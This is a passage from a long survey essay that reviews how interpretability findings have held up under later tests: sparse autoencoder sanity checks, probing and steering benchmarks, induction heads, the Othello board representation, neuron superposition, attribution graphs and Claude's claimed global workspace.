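Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the random-weights test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each trained model, on the same model before training, and on two versions in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights. One of these versions kept the trained embeddings. In a control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so no entry could track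 a particular word.

A language model wrote labels for 100 random entries from each dictionary, then used the labels to judge which tokens activated each entry. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored lower, which fits the 2023 result for one-layer transformers.

The examples suggest that entries in random networks can follow real patterns because random layers preserve information about the input tokens. In one network with entirely random weights, an entry fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described the entry as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, although the pattern was a token in the input. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in toy networks that random layers can make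 activations look sparser than their inputs.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each entry's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while in random models most entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had entries that fired on varied tokens and also had accurate labels. In earlier work on chess, Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

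The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title faults the metrics, which is the better reading. A high average label score can't establish that a dictionary contains learned features, but the experiment doesn't show that the features in a trained model are false.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a sparse autoencoder's dictionary lists the features a model uses, training the autoencoder twice should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on identical data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. Each entry has one direction for detecting its feature and another for writing it back, and an entry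 counted as shared only if both directions had the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

For a layer of Pythia-160m, 42% of the 32,768 entries were shared, compared with 30% of the 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of each one's entries had no match in the other eight.

Unshared entries tended to have worse labels, but some had very good ones. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. The absence of the first entry from a second run is better evidence that any single dictionary is incomplete than that the entry is false. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses.

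The training data matters as well as the seed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers found using chat conversations, but it did not generalise to ordinary web text.

Some researchers have tried to fix the instability with better training. Overlap was higher with longer training and in smaller dictionaries, and earlier GPT-2 studies that used smaller dictionaries and an older design had found that over 90% of entries were shared. In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed a more stable version for image models, with every dictionary entry built from averages of real activations. But stability is necessary, not sufficient, since a procedure that returned the same arbitrary directions every time would be perfectly stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that dictionaries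 can function well without reproducing the same features.

Another reply is that individual entries may be unstable while the space they cover is stable. Suppose three entries in one dictionary point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in another point along

(−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (2, 2, −1)/3

The entries within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no entry in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any entry in the other, so Paulo and Belrose's rule would count none of them as shared. The common space could still support a claim that the model stores something there, but not the label on a single entry, which is what most people read in a dictionary.

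### Probing with sparse autoencoders

By early 2025 several groups were asking whether sparse autoencoders help with anything practical. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on probing, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They thought an autoencoder's dictionary of meaningful concepts should help most when labels are scarce, unbalanced or wrong.

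For each task, they found the autoencoder's dictionary entries that differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on up to 128 of them. They compared this probe with five standard methods applied directly to the activations. Because the autoencoder probe could win on some tasks by luck, they selected the method that did best on validation data, with and without the autoencoder probe among the options, and checked whether including it improved the result on new test data.

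With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose the autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than without that option. Having the option also brought no meaningful average improvement when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. When the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs, autoencoder probes often generalised worse than ordinary ones. For example, one autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but didn't fire at all on the French translation.

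Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how a weak baseline can create a false success. Earlier Anthropic work had found that autoencoders had a slight advantage when each probe used the whole text rather than only its last token. On 60 of the tasks, autoencoder probes that used the whole text won 19.6% of the time against ordinary probes that used only the last token. When the ordinary probes also used the whole text, the autoencoder probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

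In one result that favoured the autoencoder, a single entry seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its output conflicted with many labels in a standard grammar dataset. A vote of three language models marked about a quarter of the labels as wrong. On those examples, the entry was more accurate than an ordinary probe, although the researchers also found the mislabelled sentences by checking where the ordinary probe's output conflicted with the labels.

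In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from a similar test. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. Simple linear probes did very well, but probes built on autoencoders did worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The team then gave this line of research lower priority.

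### Steering with sparse autoencoders

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests both detection and steering. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models, and a language model wrote examples with and without each concept. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The benchmark combines these so that one very low rating pulls the whole score down.

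| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

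Much of the autoencoders' poor detection score came from their labels. Using labelled examples to choose the dictionary entry raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917 without changing the dictionary, but it didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoder, so the simple methods weren't better at everything.

Counting words easily beat the autoencoder entries chosen by label, even though it uses nothing from inside the network. This shows that word counts are an easier way to find these concepts in this text, but it can't be evidence that the autoencoder's features are absent from the model.

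Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated sparse autoencoders. They labelled the autoencoders' entries by comparing them with the tags, such as "baseball", that users gave to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each entry. On several sites, the entries then steered about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but still not as well as prompting.

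This is good evidence that some entries have more control over the output than their old labels suggested. One step of the selection used a score meant to predict steering ability, but removing that step made only a modest difference. The comparison with LoRA is less reliable, because the LoRA figure came from the original *AxBench* concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that a dictionary entry already matched well. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts. A particular concept may have no good entry to steer with. The researchers describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and value it mainly as a way to check whether a label is right.

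Autoencoders have worked better than other methods on some practical tasks. Karvonen and colleagues used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, in its code. With little labelled data, this approach outperformed the alternatives they tried.

### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Researchers can use a random network to test whether training the language model mattered. They can also keep the trained model and randomise the dictionary to test whether training the autoencoder mattered. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemma and Llama models.

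The first test used artificial data whose true features were known. Each data point was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variation. One of these, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

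Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the right features. The success of TopK also gives some support to the view that better methods will solve the problem, but Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries were less stable across random seeds than the older kind.

For real activations, the researchers made three deliberately limited autoencoders. The first had fixed random directions for writing features back, and the second had fixed random directions for detecting them. The third, which they called soft-frozen, could adjust its writing directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

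These baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on label accuracy (0.87 against 0.90), on probing with single entries (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing facts without disturbing related ones (0.73 against 0.72). But most of the close scores come from the soft-frozen version, which still has plenty of room to learn. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to most useful ones. A soft-frozen direction can keep its 0.8 similarity with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point.

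The stricter baselines did clearly worse on two tests. With fixed random writing directions, reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. But the baselines matched or nearly matched the trained version on probing. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will correlate with any given concept by luck. Only the reconstruction and editing tests give evidence that the learned directions matter. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

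*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) gives a more favourable result. The task is to match equivalent items, such as terms in two languages or statements in formal mathematics, by comparing which dictionary entries they activate. The researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random one that had the same number of entries (131,072) and the same sparsity. They decided in advance to keep their title if the trained dictionary was significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. They ended up making 17 comparisons, and the trained dictionary was ahead on 16 and tied on one. Throughout the main comparison, the random dictionary did worse than even the raw activations.

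An untrained random encoder is easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' partly trained baselines, but beating it still rules out the idea that any large, sparse code would have worked.

### Unreal features and second-best tools

A feature can be real and still not be worth using. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 sparse dictionaries on a causal steering task. All 15 beat a random direction of the same size, which scored 13.4%, so each contained some real signal. Only two beat a simpler baseline, the difference between average activations. Changing only the random seed moved the score by up to 18.4 percentage points, and how well a dictionary reconstructed the activations didn't predict how well it steered.

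The comparison with a random direction tests whether the feature is real, and the comparison with average activations tests whether it is the best tool. A researcher who ran only the first would have announced a success but might have concluded from the second alone that the dictionaries had found nothing. The experiment also shows that a random control needs a fixed strength, because a large enough disturbance of any kind moves the output. At higher strengths, the random direction reached 48%.

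A tool that performs worse than a probe may still be useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, as Kenny Peng and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. An autoencoder doesn't need anyone to name the concept and supply examples, whereas the methods that did best in the *AxBench* detection test mostly do, as Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge.

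Whether a dictionary entry is real also matters less in discovery, because researchers can check what it suggests by other means. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset meant to separate human writing from ChatGPT text, and found that one of the most informative dictionary entries fired mostly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human ones often ended in a space. Researchers can confirm this difference by counting the final characters, without knowing what the entry represents inside the model.

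But an ordinary probe led to the same discovery once the researchers looked at the tokens that activated it most. Claims that a method helps with discovery therefore need to be tested against baselines, such as keyword search or reading a sample of the data for the same amount of time, by counting how many suggestions turn out to be true. Failing to find a feature in one dictionary is also weak evidence that the model lacks it if a second dictionary trained on the same activations would contain many different entries.

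## How have the best-known findings held up?

Famous findings attract follow-up tests that obscure ones may never get, so readers can compare the original evidence with later results. Induction heads, the board representation in an Othello-playing network, and the belief that single neurons can't be interpreted have all been studied for several years. Researchers have had less time to test two newer claims, both about Anthropic's Claude models.

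### Induction heads

A language model usually predicts the end of a long text better than its beginning, because it can use what came earlier. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that one kind of attention head, the induction head, might be responsible for most of it, even in large models.

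Suppose a text mentions "Kestrel Avenue", "Kestrel" appears again a page later, and each word is one token. An induction head helps the model predict "Avenue" in three steps:

1. At "Avenue", a head in an early layer records in the residual stream that the previous token was "Kestrel".
2. At the second "Kestrel", the induction head, which is in a later layer, looks for a position with that record and so attends to "Avenue".
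3. The induction head copies "Avenue" towards the output, which raises its score.

This works on random strings too, since it doesn't depend on what the words mean. It normally needs two layers, because step 2 uses the result of step 1.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as

score = average loss at the 500th token − average loss at the 50th token

In models with at least two layers, the score fell abruptly early in training to about −0.4, which means a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the abrupt change, but they acquired both when the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could do all three steps. In small models, ablating the induction heads removed much of the in-context learning. Some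 heads in larger models copied repeated text and also attended to the matching word in a translation, which suggested that the mechanism could do more than copy.

They also graded their own evidence by model size:

| Models | Induction heads do some in-context learning | Induction heads do most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention heads only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with neurons | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
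| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for the most ambitious claim, in the bottom right corner, was mainly that two changes happened at the same time. Something else that formed during the same period of training could have caused the improvement.

In 2024 Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova supplied some of the missing causal evidence. They ablated a small share of the induction heads in Llama 3 8B and in a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, to near chance. The models also benefited much less from examples in the prompt on language tasks.

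*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, a rival explanation for how models learn from examples in a prompt. Given examples such as "hot, cold; big, small", function-vector heads produce a signal that represents the task, here "give the opposite". Researchers call this signal a function vector because patching it into a prompt without examples can make the model do the task. In 12 language models, ablating function-vector heads hurt learning from examples much more than ablating induction heads did, especially in the larger models.

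Some heads scored highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left those in place, removing the other induction heads did little harm. Ablating induction heads without accounting for this overlap can therefore make an effect of function vectors look like an effect of induction, which may explain part of the 2024 result. Many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

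The 2022 study measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a web page than the 50th, while the 2025 study measured how well it learns a task from five examples. Because these are different abilities, the two results only partly conflict. Researchers have good evidence for the three steps on repeated sequences. The broader claim looks wrong for few-shot tasks in large models, and the original table already showed that this was the weakest part.

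### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue records of the game. The records contained only lists of moves such as "C4", with no board or rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network picked an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. It did almost as well when the training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

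The researchers then tried to read the board from the network's activations. Linear probes classifying each square as black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, only modestly better than on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on the random network. This gap makes it unlikely that the probe was computing the board by itself.

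"Emergent World Representations" also tested whether the Othello network used the board state that a probe could decode from its activations. The researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, and the network's predicted moves changed to those legal on the altered board. The method worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, so the network could not have been recalling a similar game.

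A year later Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. The network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Suppose a direction in the activations has the value +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, which averages about zero, so a linear probe for "black" finds nothing. A linear probe for "mine or theirs" was almost perfectly accurate. Adding or subtracting one such direction changed the predicted moves about as well as the original, more complicated method.

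The first study was right that the network represents the board but wrong that it does so non-linearly. Its probes classified discs as black or white, as a spectator would, rather than as the current player's or the opponent's, and more data would not have fixed that.

The argument since then has been about the phrase "world model". *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) proposed two tests. The network should allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and it should distinguish sequences that lead to different boards. A network trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games did badly even though nearly all its moves were legal. Random play reaches strange positions that experts avoid, which may be why the network trained on it learned the rules better.

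In the 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, another group, which included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, looked at how the random-game network works out the board and found many neurons that apply local rules, each covering a few squares. A person would instead write one short procedure for flipping discs and use it everywhere. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and others fine-tuned an Othello network to output the board and found that when it got the board wrong, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the right one. This suggests that the network keeps track of what it needs for choosing a legal move and tracks the rest less accurately.

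The Othello network has a world model if that means information about the board that the network computes and uses. The evidence is mostly against the stronger claim that it has a compact simulation that carries over to new tasks. The 2022 experiments could only have supported the weaker claim, because every test of whether the network used the information involved predicting legal moves, the task it was trained on.

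### Superposition and the return to neurons

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues gave the classic example of a polysemantic neuron, one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit in which a neuron that cleanly detected cars seemed to spread its information into neurons that mostly detect dogs, which they interpreted as superposition. If they are right, a neuron is a poor unit to study, because the network could have combined its features in many other, equally good ways.

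In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to store more features than they have dimensions. A network with two dimensions can hold five features by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon. When one feature is active, it reads as 1 along its own direction, cos 72° = 0.31 along its two neighbours, and cos 144° = −0.81 along the other two. The output neurons add a small negative constant, which cancels the 0.31, and then turn negative values into zero. This works well as long as features rarely appear together.

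Most individual neurons in language models seemed hard to interpret. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that activates on six unrelated phrases and another that responds only to French. A rater for *Towards Monosemanticity* scored the neurons of a one-layer model for interpretability, and the median was 0 out of 14. OpenAI's automated labelling project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic called uninterpretable neurons a "serious roadblock" in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), and much of the field moved to sparse autoencoders.

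These results were evidence that neurons are hard to interpret, but they did little to explain why. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, including perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons.

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped find the car circuit, withdrew the original interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata points out that if the network had hidden the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron should read the combination back out, but none does. Cammarata now regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation, and knows of no other published circuit whose structure suggests this kind of hiding.

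The essay also attributes InceptionV1's messy late layers to its architecture. When researchers first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Retraining with the original architecture still gave messy deep layers, so the original observation holds up, but its cause is in dispute.

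For language models, the essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can activate strongly in both the negative and positive directions, so Cammarata judges each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Much of what looks like a mixture of jobs is one job that branched out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

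The 90% depends a lot on what counts as one job. Someone shown "iy" and "do it yourself" without the training history would probably call them unrelated, and Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with the threshold for weak activations. Counting positive and negative poles separately also raises the figure, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles, while a 2023 rater might have called it polysemantic. The older scores came from different models and cruder tools, so it isn't possible to say how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects better models, better tools or a looser definition.

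Goodfire's technical companion has tests that rely less on judgement. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its neurons into blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Curt Tigges had earlier led the work on the sentiment direction. The team ablated the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

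- A judge model used them to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description, in the range where the neuron fires strongly, recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it.
- Text written to fit the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the weakest evidence, because random text is easy to rule out. The simulation result is much stronger, since a vague description shouldn't be able to repair the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their descriptions work best for strong activations.

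In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, came to a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a Llama neuron that promotes "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer. A list of the texts that activate it would look like a random mixture, and its automatic label doesn't mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

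The words "at once" matter because a neuron can fire on six unrelated phrases even if only one appears at a time. The toy models show why features that rarely occur together can safely share space. The 1% figure is therefore encouraging for someone interpreting a single prompt, but it doesn't show that superposition is absent.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders for tracing circuits. If so, researchers need a better reason for the extra training that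 autoencoders require than the claim that nothing simpler can work.

The most detailed criticism so far concerns model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within Goodfire's limit of 2.9% extra loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models they tested, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

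Goodfire's 92.2% figure looks less striking when it includes an expert that processes every token, which the original count left out. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. The group also suspects that mixture-of-experts neurons look selective partly because the model sorts tokens before they arrive. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model Goodfire used or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one job.

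These numbers don't refute Cammarata, because a network can have clean neurons and still use 286,000 of them on one token. But reading a whole computation may still be hard even if the neurons are "already clean". In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what texts Goodfire's results rest on and whether the results would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. The question is fair because BERT's neurons appeared to have different meanings on different datasets.

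Olah and colleagues' arguments for curve detectors included following the weights forward to see which later neurons use a feature. The same check could have caught the problem with the car circuit, but nobody showed which later neurons use the car feature. A theory that redirected years of work rested on that single example. The reversal calls for the same caution, because most of the evidence for it comes from one company and is less than two months old.

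### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a collection of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder to stand in for the model's neurons, then traced how its features influenced each other on a single prompt in a diagram they called an attribution graph. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin".

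The graph describes the stand-in model, which can differ from Claude, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". In a rhyming poem, features for "rabbit" were active before Claude wrote the line ending in that word, and suppressing them made Claude end the line with a different rhyme.

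The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a fraction of the mechanism. The published cases are successes, so they don't show how well the method works on a typical prompt. The graphs also left out what determines where attention heads attend. Later tools have begun to address this, and Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, announced circuit tracing with attention in April 2026.

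Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, but Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski released an open version of the method, Circuit Tracer. It reproduced the Dallas result in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model. The poetry result has been only partly reproduced in other models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen found that Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters often choose a rhyme in advance, but seldom write the rest of the line to lead up to it. Planning a whole line may need a larger model, or it may be particular to Claude.

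### A global workspace in Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers made the much broader claim that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report, call up on request and use for multi-step reasoning, while most of its processing goes on without them (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

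They found these representations with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, the same tool that Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream would change the final layer at that position and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of the words the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations they can build from a few of these words' directions, typically 25 or fewer. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

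When researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude gave that answer. Swapping the "Soccer" direction for "Rugby" changed the answer to rugby. The researchers also split ordinary representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. With both parts scaled to the same strength, swapping the inside part moved the new answer into Claude's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

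Some of that gap follows from the method, since the lens picks directions for their effect on words. The language experiment is harder to explain that way. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes giving Claude a passage in Spanish and swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. If the swap had simply pushed the output towards French, the continuation should have changed too.

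Anthropic published invited responses with the paper, as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, called the finding a landmark but said some signs of a workspace were missing. In brains, information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way, and feedback between regions keeps it there. They thought sudden entry had not yet been fully demonstrated in Claude, even after Anthropic added analyses in response to their questions, and that self-sustaining feedback was largely absent. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, judged the case for a workspace inconclusive.

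Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it, but declined to judge the comparison with brains. Nanda's group repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Tests with several languages and with typing errors worked, and swapping a concept had a weak but positive effect on the model's reports. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

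The most instructive result came from questions that need two facts. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first work out "France" and then look up "Paris". But "France" and "Paris" may have similar representations, so swapping one could partly swap the other and wouldn't show the order of the steps. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate fact worked better than swapping the answer, which counts against this simpler explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the Qwen questions were too easy, but for now the test doesn't support the two-step account in Qwen.

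*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a seemingly less careful attempt by a self-described beginner, reports that the logit lens, an older and simpler tool, beat the J-lens at every layer of GPT-2 small and at all but one layer of GPT-2 medium. The comparison scored how well each lens predicts the next few tokens, whereas Anthropic's main claims concern unspoken intermediate concepts in far larger models. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The post is weak evidence against the workspace, but it usefully warns that a lens can score well just by favouring commas and other common tokens.

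### Where the claims stand

| Claim | Original evidence | Later test | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads continue repeated sequences | Attention patterns, and ablations in small models | Ablations in larger models | Well supported |
| Induction heads do most in-context learning in large models | Both appeared at the same time in training | Ablations that separate them from function-vector heads | Doubtful for learning from examples |
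| An Othello network represents the board and uses it | Non-linear probes and interventions | Linear probes and simpler interventions | Well supported, in a simpler form |
| The Othello network has a world model | The same probes and interventions | Sequences that reach the same board, and transfer to a new task | Depends on the training games and the definition |
| Superposition makes single neurons unreadable | A few vivid examples, low interpretability scores and toy models | Ablation, simulation and output readings in newer models | Seriously contested |
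| Attribution graphs reveal Claude's intermediate steps | Interventions on selected prompts | Similar experiments in open models | Supported for some prompts |
| Claude has a global workspace | Swapping and removing J-space contents | A partial replication in Qwen | Working memory plausible, likeness to brains disputed |

This table can't show how often published findings hold up, because it covers only well-known ones. Findings become famous partly because they are surprising, and surprising results are more likely than unsurprising ones to shrink when someone repeats the work. On the other hand, several of these findings came from large, well-funded teams that collected more evidence than most papers contain, and three of the five began at Anthropic. To estimate the overall rate, researchers would have to repeat a random sample of papers.

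## How is the field trying to raise its standards?

Researchers have proposed four main remedies for failures like these. Authors could state the assumptions behind their claims, other people could check and repeat published work, methods could compete on shared benchmarks, and teams could judge a method by whether it helps with a practical task. Past mistakes give a rough idea of what each would catch:

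| Remedy | A mistake it might have caught | A mistake it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Stating assumptions | Treating a patched direction as the model's normal pathway when the patch may have opened a dormant one | Probing the Othello network for black and white discs, because nobody realised this was an assumption |
| Review and replication | Relying on a faithfulness score that changes with small details of the ablation | Taking interventions as evidence for the coset algorithm, because they give the same results when repeated |
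| Shared benchmarks | Comparing percentages from studies that used different ablation methods | Using label scores that features in random networks also achieve, if the benchmark uses the same scores |
| Usefulness | Improving autoencoders' reconstruction for months without checking what they are good for | Taking a successful edit as proof of where a model stores a fact |

### Stating the assumptions

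Suppose an economist finds that people who took a training course earn more than people who didn't. To conclude that the course raised their pay, the economist has to assume that the two groups didn't differ in some other way that affects pay. Economists call this an identification assumption, and they expect authors to state and defend it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They argue that the field's usual measurements leave such assumptions untested:

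| Method | Usual evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The output changes | Whether the effect travelled through the model's normal pathway |
| Steering with an autoencoder feature | The behaviour changes | Whether the feature is a basic unit or one of many ways to divide up the activations |
| Causal abstraction | A high score for matching interventions | Whether the search found a real match or created one |
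| Probing followed by ablation | The ablation has little effect | Whether the model lacks the information or stores it in more places |

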